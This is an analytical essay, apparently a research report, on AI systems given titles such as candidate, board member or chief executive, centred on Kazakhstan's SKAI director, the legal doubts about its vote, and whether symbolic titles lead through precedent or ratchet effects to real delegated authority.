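| AI mayor of Tama, Japan (2018) | Michihito Matsuda would run the city with the help of AI | Matsuda came last of three candidates, with about 4,000 votes |
| Leader Lars, Denmark (2022) | A chatbot would lead the Synthetic Party and supply its policies | The party didn't collect enough signatures to stand in the general election |
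| AI Steve, Britain (2024) | Businessman Steve Endacott would sit in Parliament and follow policies that voters shaped through a chatbot | Endacott won 179 votes |
| VIC, United States (2024) | Victor Miller would be mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and let a chatbot make the decisions | Miller lost the primary, with 327 votes |

Winning would not have given any of these systems formal authority. In Tama, Brighton and Cheyenne, a person would have held the office, and voters would have had only that person's promise to follow the AI. A mayor could also have become unable to keep that promise by losing access to the AI. Miller lost access during the campaign, when OpenAI, whose model VIC used, shut it off because he had broken its rules on political campaigning, and he had to set up the bot again.

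In September 2025, a small Japanese party called Path to Rebirth appointed an AI as its leader, which a party can do without asking voters. Its founder had resigned after the party failed to win a seat in that summer's elections to Tokyo's assembly and the upper house of parliament. Koki Okumura, the doctoral student who became the AI leader's human assistant, said the AI would help decide how to distribute the party's resources but would not dictate what members did. This role could have given the AI real power over the party's money, though the party had very little.

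The engineer Takahiro Anno had more success in Japan by running for office himself. He used AI to answer voters' questions and sort their policy suggestions, and won a seat in the upper house election in which Path to Rebirth won none. His software had a better chance of influencing legislation than any of the AI candidates, even though it had no title.

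## What do AI board members do, and is their vote a vote?

AI board members mostly analyse documents and answer questions, and no public record shows one casting a vote that changed a decision. SKAI, an AI system in Kazakhstan, has the strongest claim to a real vote. The government put it on the board of the country's sovereign wealth fund in September 2025, but Kazakh company law allows only people to be directors, so a court might well refuse to count its vote.

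### Earlier AI directors and chief executives

In May 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm, Deep Knowledge Ventures, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. VITAL searched data about biotech companies, such as their funding and clinical trials, for signs that they would succeed or fail. It would supposedly vote on investments like any other member, and the news site Fergana still repeated this in 2025. But the firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, had told *Nikkei Asian Review* in 2017 that VITAL had observer status.

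Kaminskiy also said the board had agreed not to make any investment that VITAL didn't support. If the partners kept to that, VITAL had a veto, which is stronger than a vote because the other members can't override it. The firm would then have delegated the power to block investments, even though its announcement had described something else. But the agreement was informal, and the partners could have dropped it as soon as VITAL blocked a deal they wanted. It isn't publicly known whether they ever did.

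In October 2016 the Finnish IT company Tieto put an AI system called Alicia T on the leadership team of a new data business and said the system would be able to vote. This was a management team, not a company board, so the legal rules for directors didn't apply and Tieto could have made the vote count by agreeing to count it. But Tieto isn't known to have published any decision in which Alicia T voted.

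Two companies went further in August 2022 and named AI chief executives. The Chinese games company NetDragon made Tang Yu, a "virtual humanoid robot", the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary, while people continued to run the parent company. NetDragon later credited Tang Yu with hundreds of thousands of routine approvals. If no person checked them, that was real delegation, but probably of small matters such as expense claims within a set limit. Many companies let ordinary office software do the same without giving it a title.

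The rum maker Dictador chose Mika, a robot from Hanson Robotics, which also built Sophia, Saudi Arabia's robot citizen. Mika's work included helping to choose artists to design bottles. In 2023 the company told Fox Business that human executives still made the major decisions, such as whether to fire someone.

In 2024 International Holding Company (IHC), an investment company in Abu Dhabi, created the position of "AI Observer" for a system called Aiden Insight. The system follows board discussions and offers data and recommendations, but has no vote. A year later IHC gave it a live news feed, a tool for looking up financial figures and the ability to analyse the whole portfolio, according to Fergana. These additions may well have made Aiden Insight more influential, though its formal position stayed the same.

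None of these companies is known to have given its AI a binding legal power after giving it a title. Five cases are too few to tell us much about titles in general, and companies can change their internal procedures without telling anyone. But these companies, especially Deep Knowledge Ventures and Tieto, had plenty of time to give their AI a bigger role, and AI systems improved enormously in those years.

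### SKAI's first months on the board

A vote at Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, would matter much more than one at a small venture capital firm. The fund has $96 billion in assets, including the national railway and large stakes in energy, mining and telecommunications companies. Its board approves the budget, sets the terms of bonds and decides whether to buy or sell stakes of 10% or more in other companies. Under Kazakhstan's 2012 law *On Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the government is the only shareholder and elects the board. The prime minister currently chairs it.

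On 25 September 2025 the government removed a presidential aide, Kanat Sharlapayev, from the board of the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna and elected SKAI the next day. The fund announced SKAI as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors with voting rights" in *First in the Region* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025). Nurlan Zhakupov, who then ran the fund, called this a "quantum leap" in which people and technology were starting to make decisions together. Marabai (2025) reported for Euronews, in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, that SKAI would vote on strategy, finance and governance.

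SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. Staff have loaded SKAI with the board's decisions from 2008 onward.

SKAI's first board meeting was on 17 October 2025. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the prime minister brought up the fund's support for domestic producers, and SKAI then supplied the figures. Purchases from these producers had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and SKAI predicted that they would end the year well above plan. A finance director could have provided the same information. The official account mentions no vote by SKAI or anyone else.

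One of the published figures also looks wrong. The fund had signed 7,227 contracts with 497 domestic producers, against 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. It is hard to see how 414 contracts could cover 516 producers, or how the number of contracts could have grown seventeenfold while spending less than doubled. Whoever wrote the press release may have made the mistake, but the figure also appears in the government's account, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), so apparently nobody checked it carefully before either was published.

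SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of the fund's annual report. The fund attributes all directors' absences to "objective reasons" and gives no specific explanation for SKAI's.

The board held 21 meetings in 2025. Five were in person, and the other 16 were absentee meetings, in which directors send in their votes without gathering. SKAI took part in six meetings, so at least one of them must have been an absentee meeting. Either somebody submitted a ballot on SKAI's behalf, or SKAI was counted as taking part without voting. The fund publishes attendance but not how each director voted, so we can't tell which.

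SKAI also wasn't a member of the audit committee or the committee on nominations and pay, which examine questions in detail before the board votes. The audit committee alone considered 51 matters in 2025. SKAI's analysis may still have reached these committees through staff.

The fund writes in its summary of the year that the board used AI to process information, analyse data and prepare recommendations, which is the work of an adviser. SKAI could still be an influential adviser, because it can search the board's decisions back to 2008 much faster than any director. Suppose a director asks why the board turned down a pipeline in 2012. Even a colleague who was involved may not remember the details, so SKAI's answer will probably stand unless someone checks the archive. Directors' reliance on such answers seems a more plausible source of real authority than one vote out of seven or eight.

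### Is SKAI an independent director?

The fund's documents are inconsistent about what kind of member SKAI is. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, an analysis from the law firm Unicase (Ospanov, 2025), reports that the press release called SKAI independent and that a notice to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange announced its election as an independent director. But Samruk-Kazyna's sustainability report for 2025 counts eight board members and four independent directors, all of them human. The report's *Board of Directors* section lists SKAI simply as a "Member", as did the fund's website in August 2026.

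The fund's railway company gave a third description in a draft listing document it filed in Hong Kong in June 2026. The chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis", appointed to improve transparency and decision-making. The chapter doesn't mention a vote. Investors can sue over a misleading listing document, so lawyers tend to word one more carefully than a press release. "Additional" suggests that the board would be complete without SKAI, and "pilot" suggests that the arrangement may be temporary.

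The later descriptions, which drop the word "independent", are more accurate. An independent director is supposed to have no ties that could sway their judgement, but the fund's own management provides SKAI. The change makes the original announcement look careless, but it doesn't take away SKAI's vote, since directors who aren't independent vote too.

The stock exchange seems to count SKAI as a person. In December 2025 the government elected another presidential official, Yerbolat Dossayev, to the board, and KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) reported that the board now consisted of "eight people", although one of the eight was SKAI. This is probably standard wording, but the legal dispute is about whether SKAI can count as a person.

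### Could a court refuse to count its vote?

Ospanov's analysis of the legal problem has four steps:

1. General company law applies to the fund unless the fund's own statute provides otherwise.
2. Under Article 54 of the company law, only a "natural person", meaning a human being, can be a director.
3. SKAI isn't a human being, so it can be a director only if the fund's statute contains an exception.
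4. The fund told an association of minority shareholders that it relies on Article 8 of its statute, under which the board consists of a chairman and members "elected by the Fund's sole shareholder".

Ospanov doubts that Article 8 is an exception, because it establishes who elects the directors, not who is eligible. If the right to elect directors overrode the eligibility rules, the government could also elect a company as a director, which Kazakhstan's domestic law doesn't allow.

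This seems right. According to the fund's own sustainability report, the criteria for electing board members, including independent ones, follow the company law. If that law sets the criteria for directors, it is hard to argue that its most basic criterion doesn't apply.

The phrase "only a natural person" rules out software as well as companies. The fund could have argued instead that the rule was never meant for software. The OECD recorded a similar rule in an older version of Kazakh company law, which was meant to keep companies off boards. But a country that wants a human being to answer for each vote has at least as much reason to exclude software as companies.

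Even if the appointment were valid, it isn't clear how SKAI could do a director's job. Directors may not delegate their work, but SKAI can't upload its own papers or sign a ballot. If an employee signs for it and may change its answer, the employee is the one voting. If the employee only copies SKAI's answer, a court would have to decide whether signing for a director is a form of delegation.

It is also unclear whether SKAI counts toward the quorum. Absentee votes are valid only if enough ballots arrive on time. If the board has eight members including SKAI, and at least half must vote, ballots from SKAI and three people would be enough. If SKAI doesn't count, the three remaining ballots from seven members would be too few. This probably didn't matter in 2025, because most of the human directors attended every meeting.

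#### A vote of four to three

A close vote would cause more trouble. Suppose the board has seven members, as it did in early April 2026, and votes on selling 15% of a mining company. SKAI and three people vote in favour, and three vote against. The board decides by simple majority, so the sale goes ahead, and a shareholder sues.

Under Article 58 of the company law, the shareholder would have to show that the board broke the law or the company's charter, and that the decision infringed the rights or legitimate interests of the shareholder or the company. Suppose the shareholder proves that the sale price was far too low and argues that SKAI was never eligible to vote. If the court agrees and removes SKAI's vote, the result is a three-to-three tie, which isn't a majority. The sale would then fail, unless the charter gives the chairman a casting vote and the chairman was in favour.

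If the original vote had been five to two, removing SKAI's vote would leave it at four to two, and the court could let the sale stand. But the shareholder might argue that a board with an ineligible member can't validly decide anything, however large the majority. Ospanov treats the risk to the board's decisions as an open question, and no court is known to have ruled on it.

The government is the only shareholder that could bring this case, because it owns all the shares. It would be asking a court to throw out the vote of a director it had elected. The three outvoted directors could sue instead, since Article 58 also lets a director who voted against a decision challenge it for breaching procedure. But they would have to be willing to challenge a board chaired by the prime minister.

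Outside investors, such as the company that bought the mining stake or a bank that lent it the money, may have the most to lose. Article 58 doesn't give them a right to sue over the board's decision, but they would suffer if a court annulled it. Ospanov therefore advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court annuls a decision because of SKAI. He also suggests asking the authorities to confirm that such decisions are lawful.

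SKAI's vote would matter only when the human directors split evenly, which is also when it is legally weakest, because the losing side has a strong reason to challenge it. A cautious chairman would avoid relying on SKAI in a close vote, perhaps by persuading one more director or postponing the decision.

#### The new AI law

Kazakhstan could have settled the matter in the AI law it adopted on 17 November 2025, less than two months after electing SKAI. The law took effect on 18 January 2026 (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026, *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*). *On Artificial Intelligence* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025), as the law is titled, defines an AI system as an "object of information technology". It requires owners and users to keep AI systems under continuous control, and it holds the people and organisations that create and operate the systems responsible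 for what they do. These provisions make it harder to treat SKAI as a person, and no change to the natural-person rule is known.

The law also sorts AI systems by autonomy. A low-autonomy system only makes recommendations, and a person always makes the final choice. A medium-autonomy system makes decisions that people can correct or cancel, and a high-autonomy system makes decisions that they can't. If a person decides how to cast SKAI's vote, SKAI is a low-autonomy adviser and the vote is that person's. If SKAI casts its own vote, it has at least medium autonomy, and the fund should be able to explain who can correct the vote and when. The fund isn't known to have explained this.

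The requirement of continuous control is also hard to reconcile with the idea of an independent director. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko pointed out to Fergana that people inside the fund write SKAI's instructions, and that outsiders will never know what they are. IT specialists who spoke to the site called the appointment a publicity stunt, although one thought SKAI could be very useful if the fund trained it on well-organised data. Both views could be right, because SKAI doesn't need a vote to provide good analysis.

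### AI in 70% of management decisions

The fund plans to use AI for much more than one board seat. In Samruk-Kazyna's *Message from the Chairman of the Management Board*, part of the 2025 sustainability report, Zhakupov wrote that within two years, 70% of management decisions will be made "with the involvement of artificial intelligence". Another chapter of the same report, *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, gives the target as "up to 70%" of decisions with AI "support". If "up to" is meant literally, 70% is a maximum, and a much smaller share would also meet the target.

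"Involvement" is a broad term. One manager might ask an AI assistant to shorten a ten-page memo, then reject a supplier for her own reasons. Another might sign an AI ranking of suppliers without reading the bids. Both decisions had AI support and would count equally towards the 70%, but only the second manager has given up real authority.

ABAI, one of the fund's existing systems, shows how involvement can become delegation. It helps engineers plan waterflooding, which means injecting water into an oil reservoir to push out more oil. The fund reports that ABAI has cut the time needed to prepare a decision from 40 hours to two. Engineers are unlikely to spend another 40 hours checking the result, because that would cancel the time saved. They may catch an obviously bad plan, but they will probably accept ABAI's plan in ordinary cases. This is not necessarily a problem, as the fund credits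 ABAI with 12,000 tonnes of additional oil in 2025. But relying on ABAI this way gives it more real authority over the wells than SKAI has visibly gained in the boardroom through its vote.

The fund hasn't published figures on how often managers overrule what its AI systems propose.

The board seat probably had little to do with the 70% plan. The fund ties that target to SKAI Assistant, a platform of more than 35 AI agents for work such as hiring, procurement and legal support. The fund plans to extend the agents to its portfolio companies from 2026. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* treats the assistant, the board member and a data platform called SKAI Data as separate projects. They share a name, as Albania's "Diella" products do, but wider use of SKAI Assistant wouldn't mean that the board member had gained authority.

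The seat came before the published target, as the precursor claim predicts. But the fund had already made digitalisation a priority in its strategy for 2023–2032. In early September 2025, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev set a three-year deadline for turning Kazakhstan into a "digital country", and soon afterwards the country created a ministry for AI. Under that pressure, the fund would probably have bought AI assistants even without an AI director.

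The seat might still have helped a little, because directors who saw SKAI produce useful figures in October may have been more willing to approve AI projects in December. Board minutes in which a director cited SKAI when arguing for the assistants would be evidence of this, but no such minutes are public. The fund doesn't present SKAI as the reason for the wider programme.

Polovinko suggested that SKAI was partly a nod to Diella, the Albanian minister Rama appointed about two weeks before Kazakhstan elected SKAI. This is speculation. Two weeks is a short time to build such a system, though long enough to decide to give an existing one a seat. Even if Polovinko is right that one symbolic title inspired another, that would not show that such titles lead to real delegation.

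### A new chief executive

On 1 December 2026, the government replaced Zhakupov as head of the fund with Zhenis Kassymbek, a former mayor of Astana. The same day, Tokayev complained of bureaucracy, corruption and ineffective boards of directors, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). He objected that the fund writes its own procurement rules, makes the purchases and checks its own compliance.

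SKAI had been on the board for 14 months by then, and the fund had presented it as a way to make governance more transparent. Tokayev's complaints suggest that it had not made the fund's governance visibly better. They don't prove that it failed, because many of the problems are much older and his criticism of boards wasn't directed at SKAI. SKAI analyzes board papers, so it can't do much about a conflict of interest that the directors already know about and have chosen to leave alone.

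The change of chief executive doesn't remove SKAI from the board, because the government elects its members. It may affect the 70% plan more, which Zhakupov announced and Kassymbek isn't known to have endorsed. Tokayev still wants the fund to lead in adopting new technology, so Kassymbek has little reason to abandon AI, but he could easily drop the 70% figure.

Tokayev gave the government one month to prepare reforms for the fund. The government could use them to change the natural-person rule, which would give SKAI the legal power the fund announced in 2025. It could also end the pilot with a single decision, the way it removed Sharlapayev, and the board would still have all its human members.

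## How can one grant of authority make the next one easier?

An AI's first title could lead to real power by setting a precedent, which makes the next grant more likely, or by forming part of a ratchet, which makes grants harder to take back. Both happen in law and politics, but mostly when the first step creates something that later steps can use, such as a database, trained staff or a sentence that judges can cite. A purely symbolic title creates very little that later steps can use.

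### Why wouldn't people stop at the title?

A government can call an AI a minister and still refuse to let it award contracts. In *Slippery Slopes* (1985), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer focused on why people would lose sight of obvious differences like this one. He distinguished the "instant case", a step that seems acceptable in itself, from the "danger case" that people fear. Anyone who opposes the instant case because of the danger case has to explain why people would stop distinguishing the two, and why the danger is greater than it would be without the first step.

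Schauer thought that slippery slopes of this kind depend on vague language or on later decision-makers who don't fully understand a distinction. So the mayor's critics in the invented city need to explain how an "eighth member" today could become a voting member tomorrow. They could point out that the bylaws let "members" vote by email, and that a new clerk who never saw the ceremony might send the AI a ballot.

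Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any case in which one decision materially raises the probability that other people will make a later one, which is almost exactly the precursor claim. He argues that this can happen without anyone being confused. He also answers the objection that a society that can stop now can stop later. The people who decide later may want different things, and may choose to cross the line even though they understand it.

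### Four routes from a title to a power

One of Volokh's mechanisms works without changing anyone's opinion. He imagines a vote on street cameras:

- 20% of voters oppose all cameras.
- 20% want cameras, but only if the police soon erase the recordings.
- 60% want cameras with face recognition and permanent archives.

Among both the voters who want only simple cameras and those who want full surveillance, three in ten think any new system costs too much. Full surveillance would therefore get only 42% of the vote, but simple cameras would get 56%, because voters who want full surveillance would also vote for simple cameras. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition costs almost nothing, so the objection about money disappears and the addition passes with 60%. The voters who wanted only simple cameras have helped bring about a system they oppose.

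Giving an AI a title could make it easier to grant it real authority later if the government buys something useful to go with the title. Suppose a ministry connects its AI "adviser" to the archive of grant applications so that it can comment on them in meetings. The ministry could then let the adviser reject incomplete applications by changing its settings, without a new budget. If the adviser only gives prepared speeches on a screen, the title wouldn't make later delegation any cheaper. To test this, researchers could check whether a later project reuses the connections, contracts and security approvals set up for the title. Brojka understood that Albania would buy a different AI system for procurement, which suggests that Diella hasn't saved the government much.

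A first step can also remove a legal obstacle. Police in the United States can't search every home for guns, but if a state registered guns and later banned them, the registry might give police grounds to search the registered owners' homes. If a law let an AI sit on a company board without a vote, later legislators would only have to add the vote. Kazakhstan gave SKAI its seat without changing the rule that directors must be human, so that obstacle remains unchanged.

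Volokh lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation, and finds only one kind fairly plausible, where registration makes confiscation easier in practice or in law. He thinks other mechanisms may matter more in other cases, but his judgement is a reason to look at budgets and bylaws before worrying that the public will get used to AI ministers.

Existing rules can also change opinions, because people treat them as evidence of what is right. Someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote may reasonably infer from Congress's ban that it's dangerous. Volokh cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when interviewers told people that Congress had enacted them. He expects this effect to be strongest when people have no firm views, the question seems to need expertise, and they trust the institution that made the rule.

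AI procurement meets the first two conditions, since few people know whether software can judge a bid for a bridge. Trust is more doubtful, since Albanians who think Diella is a cover for corruption might trust the software less because of its appointment. Researchers could tell a random half of survey respondents about the title, then ask everyone whether the system should be able to reject a bid without an official's approval. The question has to name a specific power, because even if a title makes people like an AI more, they may still want an official to approve its decisions.

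Volokh also quotes a 1996 prediction that a symbolic step would change attitudes. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured a total gun ban, called the federal ban on assault weapons "purely symbolic" and said its real purpose was to prepare the public for confiscation. Congress let the ban expire in 2004, and confiscation has not followed. One failed prediction doesn't refute the mechanism, but it does show that supporters who explain such a plan also warn their opponents, which is a weakness of using symbols as preparation.

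A third route is that people may not bother to object to small changes. An official who would fight a proposal to let software award grants may say nothing when the software sorts applications by date, then by completeness, then by predicted score, and finally approves the top fifty unless someone objects by Friday. An official who fought every change would look petty. Journalists also lose interest, and Volokh doubts that anyone could persuade them to cover the sixth or seventh step.

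A government that wanted to give an AI real powers without the public noticing would do better not to give it a name or title, because ceremonies are meant to attract attention. To test whether powers expand gradually in this way, researchers could look for powers that a legislature refused to grant all at once and check whether agencies later introduced them through upgrades that nobody debated.

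The remaining route is political momentum. Legislators rarely know how many votes they will lose by taking a position, so they treat the last fight as evidence of each side's strength. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer said the gun lobby's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. If a digital minister pushed an AI title through a hostile parliament, wavering members might conclude that it was pointless to resist the next AI bill.

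One grant can make the next easier by showing that AI in government is popular, but only if the first was seriously contested. The UAE's cabinet seat met no visible opposition, and Albania's governing party had a safe majority, so neither case revealed much about popularity. A good test would compare what happened after narrow wins and narrow defeats for AI titles, but parliaments have held far too few such votes.

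All four routes can also make the next grant harder. A failed pilot makes the next project look riskier, and a ridiculous title may give opponents something to mock. Volokh writes that gun registration might energise gun owners and so make confiscation less likely. He would have liked to include case studies of real slippery slopes, but found it very hard to tell whether an earlier law had caused a later one. His article is therefore weak evidence of how often slippery slopes occur, though it is a good guide to what could happen.

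### The headnote that made corporations "persons"

American judges once treated a remark with no legal force as a precedent on the rights of corporations, which, like AI systems, aren't human. In the early 1880s, the Southern Pacific Railroad refused to pay certain taxes in California. The state let most owners deduct their mortgages from the taxable value of their property, but not railroads. The company argued that this violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws. That raised the question of whether a corporation was a person.

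In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), the Supreme Court ruled for the company without deciding whether the Fourteenth Amendment protected corporations. State officials had included the railroad's fences in their valuation, although only county officials could assess them. That made the whole assessment invalid, so the court did not need to interpret the amendment.

J. C. Bancroft Davis, the court's reporter, published its opinions and wrote a headnote to introduce this one. In it he stated that corporations were persons under the amendment. He also reported that, before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite had said the court didn't want to hear argument on whether the equal protection clause applied to these corporations, because all the justices thought it did. Davis had checked this account with Waite, who found it accurate enough and let him decide whether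 to print it. Waite also noted that the court had avoided the constitutional question.

Three years later, in *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway v. Beckwith* (1889), the court wrote that corporations were persons under the amendment and that it had already held this in *Santa Clara*. *Santa Clara* had not decided the question, but judges kept citing it as if it had. In 1906 the court stated in an unrelated case that headnotes are not the court's work. By then corporate personhood rested on a series of actual rulings, and correcting the mistake about *Santa Clara* would not have undone it. In 1949 Justice William Douglas was still complaining that the court had adopted the view without giving reasons.

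There are good reasons to doubt that the headnote caused much, although this looks like a case of a symbolic grant becoming real. It may have done little more than let the court avoid explaining its reasoning. If Waite's remark was accurate, the justices already agreed and would probably have said so in the next suitable case. Justice Stephen Field had already defended the same view at length in a lower court in 1882, arguing that taking a company's property means taking it from the people who own the company. The Supreme Court had protected a corporation's charter as a contract since 1819. The legal historian Morton Horwitz argued in *Santa Clara Revisited* (1985) that later lawyers read into the case a theory of the corporation that didn't exist in 1886.

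Even that small effect required an institution that treats past statements as reasons, and judges who wanted to use this one. So far, the announcements about AI board members have had neither. The Kazakh stock exchange's reference to a board of "eight people", one of them SKAI, was just as careless as the headnote, but no court is known to have cited it. Kazakh courts also rely less on precedent than American ones do. If a judge called SKAI "a director" in a case about something else, that would come much closer to what happened with the headnote.

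Researchers could look for this kind of precedent by searching later rulings, laws and official memos for references to an AI's title. They would then have to check that the reference affected the decision. *Santa Clara* is a weak case by that standard, because the doctrine had strong support before the headnote existed.

### What makes a grant hard to take back?

A ratchet works by making it hard to go back, even if no one cites or remembers the first step. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) borrows four causes of this from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology. A system may cost a lot to set up, which makes it cheaper to continue than to start again with another. People learn to use it better. It becomes more useful as others adopt compatible systems. People also prepare for the system they expect to win, which helps it win.

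Suppose an office has used an AI to sort grant applications for three years. It has paid to connect the AI to other databases, and its clerks know which mistakes to look for. Neighbouring offices send their files in a format the system can read, and applicants have learned to write for it. The office could go back to sorting by hand, but it would quickly lose the benefit of all this.

People often call these "sunk costs", a term Pierson thinks is unfortunate. Economists use it for money that can't be recovered and so shouldn't influence the next decision. The clerks' knowledge should influence the decision, because it's still useful. Officials may also refuse to scrap a bad system because they would have to admit that they wasted money. That is a poor reason, but it can keep the system in place just as effectively.

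A title by itself costs almost nothing to set up, nobody learns anything from using it, and it doesn't need to be compatible with anything else. This may be why Romania's later prime ministers could ignore Ion so easily. But announcing a title can change people's expectations before any software exists. If Albanian builders believe that an AI will check bids from autumn 2027, they may start preparing bids that software can read, and young officials may avoid careers in tender review. If that happens, AI review will be cheaper and human review harder to staff by the time the system opens. If the builders think the minister is only for show, they won't change anything. Their spending before the launch is therefore a better measure of the title's effect than their answers to a poll.

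The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that people should rarely get stuck with an inferior option, since an investor who spots a better one can make money by backing it. Pierson replies that this protection is much weaker in politics. Agencies rarely lose their customers to a competitor, and it's hard to tell how well they are doing. A politician who changes course also faces the difficulties now, while a successor gets the benefit. In 1981 Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, refused to tackle Social Security's long-term finances because he saw them as "some other guy's problem". A minister whose AI system works tolerably might feel the same about replacing it.

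Pierson adds that politicians often design laws and institutions to be hard to change, partly to bind their opponents. This applies to an AI whose powers are written into a statute, but not to one whose title comes only from a speech.

To detect a ratchet, researchers would need to study events that gave someone a good reason to withdraw a system, such as a change of government, a scandal or a budget cut. They could then compare how often systems with and without titles survived. A system that lasts five years without such an event may not be locked in, because perhaps nobody tried to remove it.

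### Powers left over from a crisis

The economic historian Robert Higgs described a different kind of ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the American government expanded its powers in emergencies, above all the two world wars and the Great Depression, and gave up only some of them afterwards. Laws remained in force, courts had approved them, and people had grown used to them. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to fight Germany, and Franklin Roosevelt cited it in March 1933 when he closed the country's banks.

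An AI could gain powers in the same way. Suppose a flood destroys thousands of homes, and the government lets its AI "minister" pay emergency claims without an official's signature for 90 days. Afterward, officials go back to approving large claims but let the software keep paying small ones, so it already has that power when the next emergency begins. A title might help at first, because a human minister in a hurry may find it easier to defend using a system the public has heard of. But the government would also need software that can process claims, which most AIs with titles have never done.

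Critics of Higgs's theory can point out that a partial retreat isn't enough to show a ratchet, because government might have grown that much anyway. If a budget of 100 grows by 3% a year, it will be about 116 after five years. If a war pushes it up to 160 and it falls back to 116 by the fifth year, it's still well above 100, but the war has had no lasting effect. Spending after a crisis should therefore be compared with its earlier trend, and economists who have tested government spending for lasting jumps have reached mixed results.

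Government also grew a lot outside emergencies. Congress created Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, in 1965, during an economic boom. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built a larger welfare state than the United States, although it went through the Depression. So crises can't fully explain the growth of government, and they may not be the main cause.

Higgs was more concerned with the government's powers than with its spending, so budget figures alone can't show whether he was right. A law that lets a president close the banks costs nothing until someone uses it. But powers are harder to count than dollars, and the ones that survived are easier to notice than those the government gave up. It returned the railroads it had run during the First World War to their owners in 1920, and dropped most price controls in 1946. A fair test for AI would list every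 power that agencies gave to software during an emergency, check which ones remained two years later, and compare those agencies with similar ones that had no emergency.

### A model with two rates

A simple model of a single power, such as refusing late applications without a human signing off, shows how precedents and ratchets combine. Each year, a body that hasn't given its AI this power does so with probability *p*, which a precedent raises. A body that has given it takes it back with probability *q*, which a ratchet lowers.

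Now imagine many such bodies, and let *x* be the share of them in which the AI has the power. Each year a share *p*(1 − *x*) hands the power over and a share *qx* takes it back. The total stops changing when these are equal:

*p*(1 − *x*) = *qx*, which gives *x* = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

The long-run share depends only on the ratio of *p* to *q*. If *p* is 5% and *q* is 15%, the AI ends up with the power in 25% of the bodies. Doubling *p* or halving *q* raises this to 40%. Even a famous title has no effect on the share if it changes neither rate.

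The share gets there gradually. If no AI has the power at the start, the share after *t* years is the long-run share multiplied by 1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The rates in this table are invented:

| Effect of the title | *p* | *q* | AI has the power after 5 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15% | 17% | 25% |
| Makes handing over easier | 10% | 15% | 31% | 40% |
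| Makes taking back harder | 5% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Doubles both rates | 10% | 30% | 23% | 25% |

The effect of a precedent appears quickly in these figures. A ratchet has almost no visible effect after five years, but it eventually doubles the AI's share. The last row fits the weaker version of the precursor claim, since the title leads more bodies to try delegation early. However, they also give up on it more often, and the title makes no difference in the end.

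The effect of a short burst of enthusiasm also fades. If the title raises *p* to 10% in the first year only, the titled bodies are five percentage points ahead after that year, two points ahead after five years and practically level after twenty.

This fading happens because the model keeps the two rates fixed. Pierson illustrates the opposite possibility with an urn that contains one black ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Each draw changes the odds of the next, so the first draw has a lasting effect. If the first ball is black, the chance that the next one is black rises from a half to two-thirds, and black balls make up two-thirds of the full urn on average, against one-third if the first ball is red.

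An AI title would resemble the first ball only if it changed how officials used the system, and that use then made them more willing to extend its powers. A government could test this by giving a named AI adviser to 50 of 100 similar agencies, chosen at random, and the same software without a name to the rest. The test would have to run for many years. If the name worked only as a ratchet, with the rates in the table, the AI would have the power in about 10 of the 50 titled agencies after five years and in about 8 of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. After fifteen years, the counts would be about 20 and 12.

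## Do titles, names and ceremonies change what people accept from an AI?

A name or job title can make people trust an AI slightly more, and it may lead some managers to check its work less carefully. But in the most relevant experiment, calling an AI an employee didn't make managers significantly more willing to let it make decisions.

A title could lead to real delegation by changing how the people who work with a system treat it, or by changing what the public thinks is normal. Researchers have run experiments on people who work with AI, but the best evidence about the public comes from other subjects, such as same-sex marriage.

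### Names, voices and descriptions

In an early experiment, reported in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, and another had a car that could steer and control its own speed. The third group had the same self-driving car, but it was named Iris and spoke in a woman's recorded voice. Near the end of the drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit each participant's car, in an accident the researchers had made almost impossible to avoid.

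People riding with Iris stayed calmer than people in the nameless self-driving car. Their heart rates rose less, and students who watched videos of the crash thought they looked less startled. The combined effect size for these two measures was *d* = 0.68, so the average person in the Iris group was calmer than about three-quarters of the other group. The Iris group also blamed the car and its makers less for the crash (*d* = 0.44). But the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the car.

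The experiment can't show what a name does by itself, because the researchers added the name, gender and voice together. Staying calm in a crash that someone else caused is also different from failing to supervise a machine. People in both self-driving groups looked away from the road less than 3% of the time.

Names have had mixed effects on how people treat chatbots. In an experiment reported by PsyPost, people opened up more to a chatbot that had a human name and introduced itself as human, but they didn't rate it as significantly more trustworthy than the plain version.

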